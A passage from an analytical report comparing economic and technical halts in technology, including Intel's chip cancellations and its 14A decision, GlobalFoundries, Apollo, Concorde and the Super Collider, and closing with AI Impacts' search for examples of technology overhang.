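Gruener calculated in *Intel cancels top-speed Pentium 4 chip* that Intel's clock speeds rose more than 750-fold, from 5 MHz in 1979 to 3.8 GHz in 2004. That is a doubling about every 2.6 years. Intel then cancelled two faster products within six months.

In May 2004 Intel cancelled Tejas, the planned successor to its Pentium 4. Later accounts say the design was heading for 7 GHz or even 10 GHz. R&D World's *Intel Scraps Tejas, Will Focus On Dual-Core Processors* attributed the decision to continuing problems with power consumption and with making high-frequency chips in the new 90-nanometre process. In October Intel also cancelled a 4 GHz Pentium 4 and planned instead to add more cache, the fast memory on the chip, to the 3.8 GHz version (The Register, *Intel decides speed matters less these days, kills 4GHz Pentium*, 2004).

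Intel's October decision looks like an ordinary economic halt. An Intel marketing manager told Tom's Hardware, "It was not that we couldn't get there" (*Larger cache to keep Pentium 4 competitive until arrival of dual-cores*). Hobbyists were already running Pentium 4s at 6 GHz. The analyst Dean McCarron, quoted by CDRinfo, thought Intel would have sold only a few thousand 4 GHz chips before its next design replaced them, too few to pay for the testing. Intel eventually sold a processor with a standard speed of 4 GHz in 2014.

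But that last 5 percent was a small step. If speeds had kept doubling every 2.6 years, the chips of 2024 would have run at more than 700 GHz. Computer Atlas, an online reference, describes speeds as roughly flat at 3 to 5 GHz since 2004, and the fastest desktop chip that Intel sold in 2024 reached 6.2 GHz in short bursts. While nobody wanted the cancelled Pentium enough to bring it to market, no company knew how to keep doubling speeds at the earlier rate.

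Spending more money could get around the limit only slightly. Better cooling carries away more heat, which is how the hobbyists reached 6 GHz. Dennard and colleagues considered chilling the chip, which also reduces the leakage, but the temperature would have to fall in proportion to the transistor's size. Transistors a quarter as large would have to run at about 75 K, slightly colder than boiling liquid nitrogen, and other properties of the silicon would change as it cooled. Since 2004, chipmakers have spent enormous sums on new factories and made transistors much smaller, but the voltage has not fallen to match.

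### Two slow cores instead of one fast one

The same formula suggested what to do with the extra transistors. A chip needs a higher voltage to run faster, so heat rises much more quickly than speed. The figures below are for an invented processor with an aC of 20 nanofarads per core (a complete processing unit), and they ignore leakage.

| Design | Voltage | Clock speed | Heat | Clock cycles per second, all cores |
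|---|---|---|---|---|
| One core | 1.25 V | 3.2 GHz | 100 W | 3.2 billion |
| One core, faster | 1.5 V | 4.0 GHz | 180 W | 4.0 billion |
| Two cores, slower | 1.0 V | 2.4 GHz | 96 W | 4.8 billion |

Running the single core 25 percent faster produces 80 percent more heat. Two slower cores do 50 percent more work than the original and run slightly cooler. IBM and Sun Microsystems were already selling dual-core chips for large computers. Intel moved the Tejas engineers to its own dual-core projects, eWeek reported, and promised dual-core chips across its whole range by the end of 2005.

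Extra cores speed up a program only if somebody divides its work among them. If a tenth of a program has to run in sequence, no number of cores can make it more than ten times faster. The US National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) treated the change as the end of an era for programmers, who could no longer wait for a new processor to speed up their existing software. The change hurt tasks that split easily, such as drawing images and, later, training AI models, much less. Clock speeds have been level since 2004, but the total number of calculations a chip can do per second has kept rising.

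### The four questions

The table applies the four questions for judging a halt to Eddystone's steam conditions and to the old rate of increase in clock speed.

| Question | Steam at 650°C, 1960s | Doubling clock speed every 2.6 years, after 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Had anyone demonstrated it? | Yes, at Eddystone, but the metal did not last | No. Hobbyists had shown 6 GHz, which is less than one doubling |
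| Would more money at the time have bought it? | Partly. It would have paid for repairs and spare parts, but no suitable steel was for sale | No, apart from small gains through cooling |
| Did a payer refuse after seeing the cost? | Yes. Utilities ordered plants with cooler steam | Only for particular chips, such as the 4 GHz Pentium |
| Did work resume without a new discovery? | No. It waited for better steels | It has not resumed |

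The answers for steam are mixed because of how its costs rose with temperature. A utility could run a plant at up to about 565°C for a reasonable price and somewhat hotter for a high one, but at 650°C the plant kept breaking. Managers saw the repair bills and lost output, and sensibly chose lower temperatures for financial reasons. A subsidy in 1965 might have produced several more plants like Eddystone, with cracks in the same places.

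## The rising cost of making chips, 1965 to 2026

Although clock speeds levelled off, chipmakers have kept fitting more transistors onto each chip, in ever more expensive factories. Most of the companies that once made the most advanced chips gave up because they could not sell enough to cover the cost. In July 2025, Intel, one of the last three still making them, warned investors that it might stop too.

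### Moore's law and Rock's law

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, wrote in *Electronics* magazine that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. Ten years later he revised his forecast to a doubling every two years. His argument was about cost, although people usually remember Moore's law as a forecast about numbers. Putting very few components on a chip is wasteful, because handling and packaging cost much the same whatever is on it, but a chip with too many will probably contain a flaw, which can ruin the whole chip.

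Suppose a chip costs $10 to make and package. If it has 20 components and 90 percent of the chips work, each usable component costs 56 cents. With 50 components and 70 percent working, the cost falls to 29 cents. With 100 components, perhaps only 20 percent of the chips work, and the cost goes back up to 50 cents. Moore thought that in 1965 the cost per component was lowest at about 50 components per chip. He expected that number to reach 1,000 by 1970, with each component costing a tenth as much as in 1965.

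Rock's law holds that the cost of chipmaking equipment doubles every four years, and many people apply it to whole factories. It is named after Arthur Rock, an investor who helped to finance Intel.

The most expensive equipment is for lithography, which uses light to print the circuit pattern on a disc of silicon called a wafer. Shorter wavelengths can print finer lines. The newest machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, sells them. Engineers call each generation of manufacturing a *node* and name it by a size, such as 7 nm, that no longer matches any part of the transistor. TSMC, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, is the largest *foundry*, a company that makes chips for others to sell. The prices below are approximate and not adjusted for inflation.

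| Date | Factory or machine | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1990s | A leading-edge factory | over $1 billion |
| 2007 | Intel's Fab 32 in Arizona, for 45 nm | $3 billion |
| 2018 | TSMC's Fab 18 in Taiwan, for 5 nm | $17 billion |
| 2025 | TSMC's plan for Arizona, per factory | up to $27 billion |
| 1973 | Perkin-Elmer's Micralign lithography machine | $100,000 |
| About 2010 | A lithography machine using ordinary ultraviolet light | $50 million |
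| 2018 | An EUV machine | $120 million |
| 2024 to 2026 | An EUV machine with wider-angle optics | $350 million to $400 million |

The Arizona figure is a $165 billion plan divided by its six factories, although the money also covers packaging plants and a research centre. Elon Musk is planning an even newer project in Texas, a chipmaking complex called Terafab. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's massive Terafab chip-making facility starts to take shape* puts its initial investment at $16.8 billion.

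The price of lithography machines has followed Rock's law closely, rising nearly 4,000-fold in about 50 years, or doubling roughly every four years. The cost of a factory has risen more slowly, with a doubling time closer to six years, partly because each new machine processes more wafers than the one it replaces. If factory costs had doubled every four years from $1 billion in 1995, a factory would have cost more than $50 billion by 2018.

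### How many wafers pay for a factory

A factory costs nearly the same whether it is busy or idle, so its owner needs a minimum volume of work. In a hypothetical example, a company spends $20 billion on a factory that can process 50,000 wafers a month. Its equipment will be out of date in five years, so the company must recover $4 billion a year. Each wafer sells for $18,000 and uses $8,000 worth of materials, labour, power and maintenance, which leaves $10,000 towards the cost of the factory.

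The company therefore needs to sell 400,000 wafers a year ($4 billion divided by $10,000), or about 33,300 a month.

| Wafers per month | Factory cost per wafer | Total cost per wafer | Yearly profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $33,300 | $41,300 | −$2.8 billion |
| 20,000 | $16,700 | $24,700 | −$1.6 billion |
| 33,300 | $10,000 | $18,000 | 0 |
| 50,000 | $6,700 | $14,700 | +$2.0 billion |

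This ignores the cost of capital. If investors want 10 percent a year on their money, the company must recover about $5.3 billion a year, and the minimum rises to 44,000 wafers a month. The factory then has to run at 88 percent of capacity or more for five years to give them that return.

If each wafer holds 600 working phone processors, even the lower minimum is 240 million processors a year, about a fifth of the smartphones sold in a typical recent year. Very few chip designs sell that well, so a foundry has to combine many customers' orders.

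Developing the node is another fixed cost, and it stays the same however many factories a company has. Suppose it is $1 billion a year. That adds $1,667 to the cost of each wafer for a company with one full factory, but $417 for a rival with four full ones. The smaller company could be just as good at engineering and still lose money at the rival's price.

### More researchers for each doubling

Development has also become much more expensive. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb compared the growth in transistors per chip with the research behind it. They divided the research spending of chipmakers and their equipment suppliers by the wages of skilled workers to estimate how many researchers the money could employ.

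The number of transistors on a chip grew by about 35 percent a year from 1971 to 2014. By 2014, keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The number of researchers needed to double the transistor count therefore doubled about every ten years.

The measure is imperfect because some of that research went into designing products or saving power, which transistor counts don't measure. But an 18-fold increase is too large for this to explain. The industry could afford the increase because chip sales grew enormously over the same years. The steady growth in transistor counts therefore depended on the industry's rising revenue.

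### The larger wafer that nobody adopted

Chipmakers can lower the cost of each chip by using larger wafers, because many manufacturing steps process a whole wafer at once. They moved from 200 mm to 300 mm wafers around 2000, and in 2008 Intel, Samsung and TSMC announced that they wanted to start trial production on 450 mm wafers by 2012. A 450 mm wafer has 2.25 times the area of a 300 mm one.

In 2011 the three companies, with IBM and GlobalFoundries, formed a consortium in Albany, New York, to develop the equipment. Its engineers printed circuit patterns on 450 mm test wafers. But ASML paused its work on 450 mm machines in late 2013, and the consortium had broken up by early 2017. Chipmakers still use 300 mm wafers.

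The main difficulty was who would pay. Equipment makers would have had to redesign nearly every machine, and many felt they had not yet earned back what they spent on the change to 300 mm wafers. Chipmakers would have received most of the savings. Equipment makers might also have sold fewer machines if one large machine did the work of two smaller ones, so their return looked too small to justify the cost.

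Chipmakers tried to share the cost of moving to 450 mm wafers. In 2012 Intel agreed to invest about $4 billion in ASML, partly to speed up that work. But the expected savings were shrinking. A lithography machine exposes a wafer one patch at a time, so a larger wafer takes longer, and lithography was becoming a larger part of the total cost. Chipmakers and ASML put their money into EUV, which they needed more urgently. The 450 mm project stopped for economic reasons, but this did fairly little harm because transistors could keep shrinking on the existing wafers.

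### GlobalFoundries stops at 7 nm

On 27 August 2018 GlobalFoundries, a foundry owned by Mubadala, Abu Dhabi's state investment company, announced that it had stopped all work on its 7 nm node. It also ended its 5 nm and 3 nm research. According to IEEE Spectrum's *GlobalFoundries Halts 7-Nanometer Chip Development*, the company had already installed at least one EUV machine at its factory in Malta, New York. GlobalFoundries said too few customers needed 7 nm chips to make the node profitable. Tom Caulfield, its chief executive, said most chip designers wanted to get more use out of each generation because designing for a new one costs so much.

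GlobalFoundries' chief technology officer, Gary Patton, told Shilov and Cutress (*GlobalFoundries Stops All 7nm Development*, 2018) that technical problems had not driven the decision to stop. A company would probably say this even if it weren't true, and GlobalFoundries' schedule had slipped. It had promised trial production in early 2018, but customers' first designs were not due until the last quarter. Still, 7 nm production was feasible for at least one company, since TSMC was already making the chips.

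GlobalFoundries lacked production volume. Its only leading-edge factory could process 60,000 wafers a month and was already filling up with profitable 14 nm work. Shilov and Cutress estimated that, to compete, the company would have needed another $10 billion to $15 billion from Mubadala for a new or larger factory and another node or two. Mubadala had already put in well over $20 billion in ten years, and the company had still not made a profit. Its most important customer, the processor designer AMD, had already chosen TSMC for its first 7 nm product.

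GlobalFoundries also could not have made 7 nm chips and then stopped. Customers choose a foundry years ahead and want to know that it will offer 5 nm and 3 nm when they need them. To win customers for 7 nm, the company would have had to commit to those later steps too, and their costs were higher and much less certain.

GlobalFoundries' decision fits the definition of an economic halt unusually well, but it halted just one company, leaving only Intel, Samsung and TSMC at the leading edge. GlobalFoundries turned to specialised chips for radios, cars and other devices, and made its first annual profit in 2022.

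### Why the industry kept going

Around 2001, some two dozen companies could make chips at the most advanced node, which was then 130 nm. Most of them later stopped developing more advanced nodes, as GlobalFoundries did. Their customers still wanted better chips and took their orders to the companies that remained, which made the next step easier for those companies to afford. AMD, for example, moved its most advanced work to TSMC, so TSMC could spread its fixed costs over more wafers just when GlobalFoundries could not.

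This consolidation can't continue indefinitely. The number of companies can fall from two dozen to three, and then to one, but a company that already has all the orders can increase its sales only if the market grows or customers pay more. Governments may also prefer to pay for factories at home, as Japan is doing by largely financing Rapidus, a new company that is trying to make 2 nm chips.

Customers have paid a lot more. In 2020 Saif Khan and Alexander Mann, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, modelled what foundries charged for a wafer at each node and the price of a hypothetical chip with a fixed number of transistors.

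| Node | First year of mass production | Price per wafer | Price of the same chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 2004 | $1,650 | $2,433 |
| 28 nm | 2011 | $2,891 | $453 |
| 16 nm | 2015 | $3,984 | $331 |
| 7 nm | 2018 | $9,346 | $233 |
| 5 nm | 2020 | $16,988 | $238 |

A 5 nm wafer cost nearly six times as much as a 28 nm wafer but held about eleven times as many transistors, so each transistor cost about half as much. Press reports have since put the price of TSMC's 2 nm wafers at around $30,000.

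### Whether transistors still get cheaper

Moore's law in its original sense requires the cost per transistor to keep falling. That happens only when the number of transistors on a wafer grows faster than the wafer's price. If the price rises by 40 percent, each transistor costs 12.5 percent less when the number of transistors rises by 60 percent, but about 8 percent more when it rises by only 30 percent.

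Khan and Mann's figures suggest that the decline slowed and then stopped. The price of their hypothetical chip fell by 81 percent in the seven years to 2011 and by 49 percent in the next seven, then rose slightly at 5 nm. Others think the decline stopped much earlier. In December 2023 Milind Shah, an engineer at Google, presented a chart in which the cost per transistor had been roughly flat since 28 nm. But Intel's managers said in the mid-2010s that the company's cost per transistor was still falling at 14 nm.

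These claims conflict less than they seem to. Intel was describing its manufacturing cost, while Google pays a foundry's price, which includes the foundry's profit. The change in cost also depends on the chip. The small memory cells built into processors hardly shrank between TSMC's 5 nm and 3 nm nodes, so a chip with a lot of memory gained much less than one made mostly of logic. Prices also change as a foundry learns to make fewer faulty chips, so a comparison in a node's first year makes the node look worse than it will later. Cost per transistor seems to have fallen far more slowly since about 2011 than before, and not at all for some customers.

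Yet they buy the newer chips, mainly because these use less electricity. Intel expects its 14A node to need 25 to 35 percent less power than its predecessor for the same performance, according to the Chinese report *英特尔14A制程计划公布* (凤凰网, 2026). An AI processor drawing one kilowatt for five years would use about $3,500 of electricity at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, so a 30 percent saving would be worth $1,050. With 50 such processors on a wafer, the saving would exceed $50,000, more than the reported price of a 2 nm wafer. Real savings would be smaller, because the memory beside the processor also uses power. But the example shows why a data centre might pay for better transistors even if they are no cheaper, while a washing machine maker would not.

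### Intel's warning about 14A

Intel used to need few outside customers because its own processors filled its factories. Filling them became harder as each node grew more expensive and Intel fell behind TSMC. In 2021 Intel set out to become a foundry as well. It planned to catch up with TSMC at its 18A node and follow that with 14A (for 14 ångströms, or 1.4 nm).

In a July 2025 quarterly filing, quoted in CRN's *Intel*, Intel told investors that 14A and later nodes might not be economical without "a significant external customer." It said it might "pause or discontinue" them if it didn't find one. Lip-Bu Tan, who had become chief executive that spring, said he would not spend money on 14A factories until the process had shown good results and customers had committed to buy in volume. Intel was cutting 15 percent of its workforce at the time. It could wait for a while because it planned to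 use 18A for at least three generations of its own processors.

Intel's engineers thought they could make 14A work, and the filing did not suggest otherwise. But Intel's managers doubted that enough wafers would sell, as GlobalFoundries' managers had in 2018.

### What changed by July 2026

A year later Intel decided to go ahead. On 23 July 2026, Tan and Zinsner (2026) said in *CEO/CFO Earnings Call Comments* that Intel would begin trial production of its own products on 14A in the second half of 2027 and had fully committed to high-volume production in 2028. Tan's reasons were "encouraging external customer progress" and greater demand for Intel's own products.

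The second reason has far more evidence behind it. AI companies mostly buy specialised processors, which Intel hardly sells. But AI agents also run ordinary software, search files and call other programs, and much of this happens on the general-purpose processors that Intel does sell. Revenue from Intel's data centre and AI group was 59 percent higher than a year earlier. Hsiao (2026) reports in *Intel says supply, not demand, is its ceiling* that the company expected to be short of chips through the end of the year.

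Intel said that AI-driven businesses brought in about 70 percent of its revenue, which is a generous count. The data centre group earned $6.3 billion of the $16.1 billion total, or 39 percent, so most of the rest of the 70 percent presumably came from laptops that Intel markets as AI PCs.

The condition had also changed. Intel's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the quarter that ended in March still warned that the company might drop 14A, but now only if it could not find enough committed demand from outside customers and its own products combined. The new wording may partly be a clarification, since Tan had also mentioned internal demand in 2025. But the 2025 filing made the node depend on a significant outside customer, and Intel committed to 14A a year later without naming one. *Intel commits to 14A mass production in 2028* (2026), from Tom's Hardware, concluded that Intel apparently still had none.

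Intel could also raise money more easily. The US government had taken a stake of about 10 percent in August 2025, and SoftBank and Nvidia had together invested about $7 billion. By mid-2026 the company held about $30 billion in cash and short-term investments. That August it sold another $20 billion of shares to pay for more capacity (Martin, 2026, *Intel’s CEO Is ‘Disappointed’ It Couldn’t Meet ‘Strong’ CPU Demand*). It expected capital spending to exceed $20 billion in 2026 and to be significantly higher in 2027.

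The technical work was going well too. Tan said in July that 14A had fewer defects than 18A at the same stage of development. In October Intel released a nearly final design kit, the set of rules and models that engineers need to lay out a chip. Killian (2026) explains in *Intel 14A Chip Process Advances Toward Production With PDK 0.9* that Intel had checked the kit against real test chips, so customers could start on commercial designs.

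### What outside customers have promised

The firmest outside interest in 14A comes from Terafab. In an unusual arrangement, Terafab will license the process from Intel, and Musk's team will build and run the factory (HardverFokusz.hu, *Az Intel és Elon Musk közös Terafabot épít*, 2026). The licence fees could help pay for developing the node, but the deal would not bring production to Intel's own factories, and a $20 billion plant has to be kept full to recover its cost. Intel reaffirmed the deal in October, when Musk was denying rumours that TSMC would take over the project (Shilov, *Musk rejects rumors of TSMC takeover of Terafab*, 2026).

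Other large companies are only evaluating 14A. TechSpot's *Amazon, Apple, AMD, Google, Tesla, Microsoft, Nvidia, and Qualcomm* (2026) lists eight that were reportedly doing so in September. Evaluating a new node costs a company far less than designing a product for it, and can help the company bargain with TSMC.

In November Tan announced that Intel had signed its first outside customer for 18A. Stan (2026) adds in *Intel signs its first outside 18A customer* that the unnamed company will use 18A-P, an improved version of that node, rather than 14A. The announcement was strange because Intel had earlier named Amazon and Microsoft as 18A customers, and the Japanese designer Socionext had said in August that it would use 18A-P. Evidently, not all the companies described as customers had placed large orders.

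Intel's chief financial officer, David Zinsner, said on 1 December that some foundry customers were considering buying shares in the company (EconoTimes, *Intel CFO Says Foundry Clients Are Considering Equity Investments*, 2026). They were also discussing paying in advance (Shilov, *Intel Foundry customers mulling equity investments, CFO reveals*, 2026), although Intel said it did not need the money. No prepayment had been announced, but one would be much better evidence than an evaluation, because the customer would lose something by changing its mind.

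For now, almost all of the foundry's revenue comes from Intel. In the second quarter of 2026 the foundry lost $2.1 billion on revenue of $5.8 billion, of which outside customers paid $293 million, or 5 percent. The AI boom that made 14A look affordable also threatens Intel's other sales. AI data centres have bought so much memory that PCs have become more expensive, and in October Intel forecast that its PC revenue would fall by 20 percent in one quarter.

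Intel may also make few 14A chips at first. Tom's Hardware notes that the company usually starts a new node at its development plant in Oregon, where volumes are fairly low, and that products might not appear until 2029. Most of the spending on full-scale production is still to come, and Zinsner told investors that Intel would match it closely to customer demand.

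## What separated economic halts from technical ones

The cases differ hugely in scale. Intel was unsure for about a year whether to go ahead with 14A, while nobody has landed on the Moon for nearly 54 years. The same four questions still apply to every case. The table defines each step narrowly because looser wording would change some of the answers.

| Step | Had anyone demonstrated it? | Would more money at the time have bought it? | Did a payer refuse after seeing the cost? | Did work resume without a new discovery? |
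|---|---|---|---|---|
| More Moon landings after 1972 | Yes, six times | Yes | Yes, the US government | Partly. A crew flew around the Moon in 2026 |
| A successor to Concorde | Yes, by Concorde itself | Yes, though it would have lost money | Yes, airlines and governments | Not yet |
| A 40 TeV collider | Only its magnets, in small numbers | Very probably | Yes, Congress | No |
| Steam at 650°C, 1960s | Yes, but the metal did not last | Partly | Yes, utilities | No, it waited for better steels |
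| Doubling clock speeds every 2.6 years, after 2004 | No | No, apart from small gains | Only for particular chips | No |
| 7 nm chips at GlobalFoundries | Yes, at TSMC | Probably | Yes, the company's managers | No, but other companies never stopped |
| Intel's 14A chips | In part, on test chips | Probably | No, but Intel warned that it might | Work never stopped |

The best way to tell economic halts from technical ones is to ask whether more money would have made the next step possible. A refusal to pay is weaker evidence of an economic halt than one might expect, because managers usually encounter physical limits as costs. Utilities rejected hotter steam after seeing the repair costs, just as Congress rejected the collider after seeing the estimates, but the utilities also had no steel that would have fixed the problem.

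### Answers that are hard to fill in

More money would certainly have produced another supersonic airliner, but probably not a profitable one, since NASA and American manufacturers looked for such a design in the 1990s and gave up. Adding "at a competitive cost per seat" to the definition of the next step therefore turns this into a technical halt. Almost any economic halt can be reclassified this way. For example, nobody knew how to build a cheap Moon rocket. The distinction holds only if the step is defined as a level of performance, without a price.

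It is also debatable whether supersonic flight is coming back without a new discovery. When the US government proposed to lift its speed ban, FAA's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces Supersonic Flight Is Coming* (2026) credited "massive innovations in supersonic technology". That overstates their role, because the first flights would rely on warm air bending sound upwards, which is old physics, though better ways of predicting where a boom will go have probably helped.

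The best evidence that the Texas collider could have been built with enough money came after Congress cancelled it in 1993. At that time, nobody had mass-produced magnets of the kind it needed. CERN later installed stronger ones in the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), and they worked. The weaker Texas magnets would very likely have worked too, but it was not unreasonable for members of Congress to doubt that at the time.

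TSMC's success shows that 7 nm chips were possible, but not that GlobalFoundries could have made them on time. GlobalFoundries was already behind schedule when it stopped developing them. More money would have paid for a factory, but the company would still have lacked enough customers to fill it.

The Intel row describes a near miss. It is useful because it is the only case here in which a payer announced the conditions for a halt and then changed its mind.

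### Conditions that recur in the economic halts

Five conditions recur in accounts of these halts: a single payer who could refuse, a next step that could not be taken in parts, little return before completion, a cheaper substitute that served most users, and cost estimates that people no longer believed. No single condition explains all the halts, since each was absent from at least one.

Congress could end both Apollo and the Super Collider by not funding them. But about two dozen companies once paid for leading-edge chipmaking, and as most of them dropped out, their customers moved to the remaining companies. Even if Intel had abandoned its 14A node, the industry would have had a close equivalent. Tom's Hardware notes that TSMC plans a similar node, A14, on about the same schedule, and that TSMC says several customers have already completed chip designs for it.

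But having many potential payers doesn't guarantee that one will pay. Dozens of airlines could have bought Concorde, but nearly all refused because they faced the same fuel costs and could buy the Boeing 747 instead. Having several payers helps keep a technology going only if they have different reasons for paying. The two governments that built Concorde had different reasons, as well as a treaty that made leaving expensive, and they finished the aircraft.

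The Super Collider's designers could have asked for a smaller ring, but a ring of any size would have been useless to physicists until it was complete. In 1970, by contrast, the government could buy further Apollo landings one at a time, for very little, and it still stopped. The government faced an all-or-nothing choice only after the factories had closed, when nobody could buy another landing without first paying for a whole new rocket.

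Funders can sometimes split a step that looks indivisible, as CERN did by putting its proton collider in a tunnel it had already dug for another machine. A step can also be larger than it looks. When GlobalFoundries was deciding whether to pursue its 7 nm process, its customers wanted to know its plans for the two nodes after that.

A collider also produces no physics until it is finished. It does produce jobs, but the space station created more of them in more states, and it survived the Congress that cancelled the collider. Apollo, by contrast, delivered nearly everything the government wanted with the first landing, and then lost its purpose. An early return therefore helps a project get finished but does little for the step after it. Funding for that step depends on what the payer expects to get from it, regardless of what earlier spending brought in.

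The existence of a substitute doesn't distinguish economic halts from technical ones. Several economic halts had one: passengers who could not afford Concorde took the 747, physicists who lost the Super Collider joined the LHC, and most chip designers in 2018 could manage with 14 nm. But nobody offered a cheaper way to land people on the Moon, and the landings still ended because so few people in power wanted them. Technical halts had substitutes too. Computer makers replaced the ever-faster processor core with two slower ones, and utilities went on using cooler steam. A substitute makes either kind of halt easier to live with, and so probably longer.

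Projects have stopped both when payers distrusted the cost estimates and when they trusted them. The rising estimates for the Super Collider convinced many members of Congress that nobody was in control of the costs. GlobalFoundries' managers refused to pay for the next step because they believed their estimates, and by 1970 NASA knew well what a Moon landing cost. Lost credibility does not always stop a project, either. Congress keeps paying for the Artemis programme, which is years late and billions of dollars over budget. Bad estimates seem to do the most damage when the payer has to vote on the project every year and already doubts its value.

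None of the five conditions was present in every economic halt, and most of them also appear in projects that went ahead. What happened to demand separates the two kinds of halt better. The American government stopped wanting Moon landings, and airlines stopped wanting supersonic aircraft once they had seen the 747. In the technical halts, people wanted the step as much as ever. Computer users in 2004 would gladly have bought a processor twice as fast. American utilities had more reason to want efficient plants when fuel became more expensive in the 1970s, but they still retreated from high pressure. GlobalFoundries is a partial exception, because its customers wanted 7 nm chips but could get them from TSMC.

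### How halts end

An economic halt can end when someone new pays for the next step, the step becomes cheaper or a rule changes, whereas ending a technical halt requires a new design or material.

| Halt | Length by December 2026 | What ended it, or might | Cost of restarting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crewed flights to the Moon | 53 years, until April 2026. Landings have not resumed | A new rival, and companies that share the cost of landers | $93 billion projected through fiscal 2025 |
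| Supersonic passenger service | 23 years so far | A changed rule and private investors | Unknown |
| A 40 TeV collider | 33 years so far | Several governments and donors together | About $19 billion for a tunnel and a first machine that would not reach 40 TeV |
| Leading-edge chips at GlobalFoundries | 8 years so far | Nothing in sight | $10 billion to $15 billion in 2018, and surely more now |
| Steam at 650°C | More than 60 years | New steels | Unknown |
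| Doubling clock speeds | 22 years so far | Would need a new kind of switch | No price would do it yet |

It is hard to tell from the length of a halt whether its cause was economic or technical. The longest plateau listed in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, in the record for the highest altitude people have reached, was economic and had lasted 53 years at the time. The halt in raising steam temperatures, which was mainly technical, lasted about as long. The quickest reversals do seem to be economic, since a funder can change its mind faster than engineers can solve a metallurgical problem.

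No halt in the table ended because the step had become cheaper. The Moon became more expensive to reach. Scott told Congress in 2024 that the Artemis campaign would cost $93 billion between fiscal years 2012 and 2025. That is about a third of what Apollo cost after inflation, going by the figures in *NASA will spend $93 billion on Artemis moon program by 2025*, and no Artemis crew had flown by the end of that period. The comparison is a little unfair to Artemis, because the count starts about six years before the programme was announced, when NASA was already developing its rocket and capsule. The figure is also old, since New Space Economy's *The $93 Billion Question* traces it to a 2021 audit.

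Even a short retreat can harm a company. James (2026), in *Intel's fab roadmap examined*, points out that Intel cancelled factories in three countries and then ran out of capacity. Its managers had judged demand correctly for 2025 but not for 2026.

New funders ended or prevented more of these halts than anything else. The US government and private investors put money into Intel when it was weakest, and Shilov reports that some customers may now buy shares to secure production capacity. This would solve an old problem in the foundry business, where one company pays for a factory and others get much of the benefit. CERN also needs new funders for its next large collider.

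Changing a rule revives a technology only if the rule was holding it back. If the United States lifts its speed ban and airlines still don't order supersonic aircraft, that would suggest the ban mattered less than its critics have claimed.

### Whether technologies catch up after a pause

While a technology is stopped, the things it depends on may keep improving, so it could leap forward when work resumes. The unused potential that builds up in the meantime is called an *overhang*. *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* describes a search for such leaps by Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts. He looked for them because of a worry that if governments banned progress in AI for some years while computer chips kept improving, developers might catch up afterwards in a dangerous rush.

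Heninger examined several hundred graphs from 21 case studies that AI Impacts had done and from the Performance Curve Database, whose 135 entries mostly track a technology's average cost and the quantity produced. He looked for a clear trend, then a pause, then a burst of growth that returned to the old trend line. The pause had to have an outside cause, such as a war or a regulation, and better inputs had to explain the burst. He also considered technologies that governments had banned and later fully permitted.

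He answered "No," and the closest case he found was the land speed record, which nobody broke between 1939 and 1947 and which barely moved until 1963. The Second World War had turned industry to other work. Engineers developed jet engines for aircraft during the war, but private buyers could not easily get one until after 1958. Craig Breedlove's jet car reached 407 miles per hour in September 1963, although the record was at first unofficial because the car had only three wheels and its engine didn't drive them.

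The record then began to rise much faster. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in land speed records* puts the rate of progress at 1.8 miles per hour per year just before the second jet car of 1964, and at 164 miles per hour per year from then through 1965. One year of progress at the new rate would have taken 91 years at the old one. But the rapid progress was brief, did not quite bring the record back to the trend line of the 1920s and 1930s, and was followed by another pause. Heninger also points out that hardly anyone was trying to break the record. Even the most expensive record cars cost only tens of millions of dollars, and if more had depended on the record, somebody might have put a jet engine in a car sooner.

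Fibre-optic cables fit the pattern on the graph much better, with a pause from about 1985 and then a rapid return to the trend. But the cause was technical, because the fourth generation of cable needed three major changes at once, while most earlier ones had needed only one. Particle accelerators also alternated between slow and fast periods, as physicists exhausted one design and then found another. American Prohibition, from 1920 to 1933, might have been a good test because industry in general improved a lot in those years, but Heninger found no comparable figures for the cost of alcohol before and after. Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly become cheap.

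Heninger offers three explanations, which he calls speculative:

- Governments rarely lift a ban completely. American scientists stopped all experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974, and when they resumed, strict guidelines took the place of the ban.
- A ban drives away investors and skilled people. The investors may return quickly, but the people take longer.
- The inputs may stop improving too, if the technology was one of their main customers. Jet engines were safe from this because racing cars bought almost none of them.

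Readers challenged Heninger on the forum LessWrong, where his article appeared as *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*. One proposed the Washington Naval Treaty as an example. It limited the building of battleships until 1936, and the American fleet then grew several times over in the Second World War. Heninger found something like catch-up for the United States and possibly Italy, but not for any other great power. He also learned that the data were wrong by a factor of ten in places. He replied that the size of a navy depends mostly on the international situation anyway. That seems right, since the United States would have built many ships in the 1940s even without the treaty.

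American nuclear reactors were getting cheaper in the 1960s until safety regulation reversed the trend. Heninger observed that advocates of nuclear power expect looser rules to cut construction costs by a factor of ten at most, whereas extending the old trend to today would imply a factor of a million. A reader objected that engineers have designed several generations of better reactors that hardly anyone has built, and that these designs are an overhang. But the reader expected growth to be slow while the industry rebuilt itself and to speed up only later, which is close to Heninger's view that progress usually resumes at the old rate or a slower one.

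How much of Heninger's work applies to economic halts depends on why the funder stopped. He excluded pauses caused by difficulties within the technology, including steeply rising costs. A funder who loses interest for other reasons is closer to the outside interruptions he was looking for. Apollo, for example, ended because of politics and budgets while flying to the Moon was getting easier.

His explanation about bans hardly matters for an economic halt, since a new funder can start spending without waiting for a repeal. A quick recovery may therefore be more likely than after a ban. The other two explanations fit the historical cases well. Apollo's engineers found other jobs, and many of its suppliers disappeared because nobody else was buying parts for Moon rockets. Airliner engines improved enormously after Concorde, but mainly by using larger fans, which suit supersonic flight poorly.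 Better computers helped, but they were not what Moon rockets or supersonic airliners lacked most.

Another reader suggested a test that would suit economic halts better, though nobody in the discussion tried it. When an important patent expires, the price of the patented input may fall quickly, and one could then check how fast the products that use it improve.

### The trouble with famous cases

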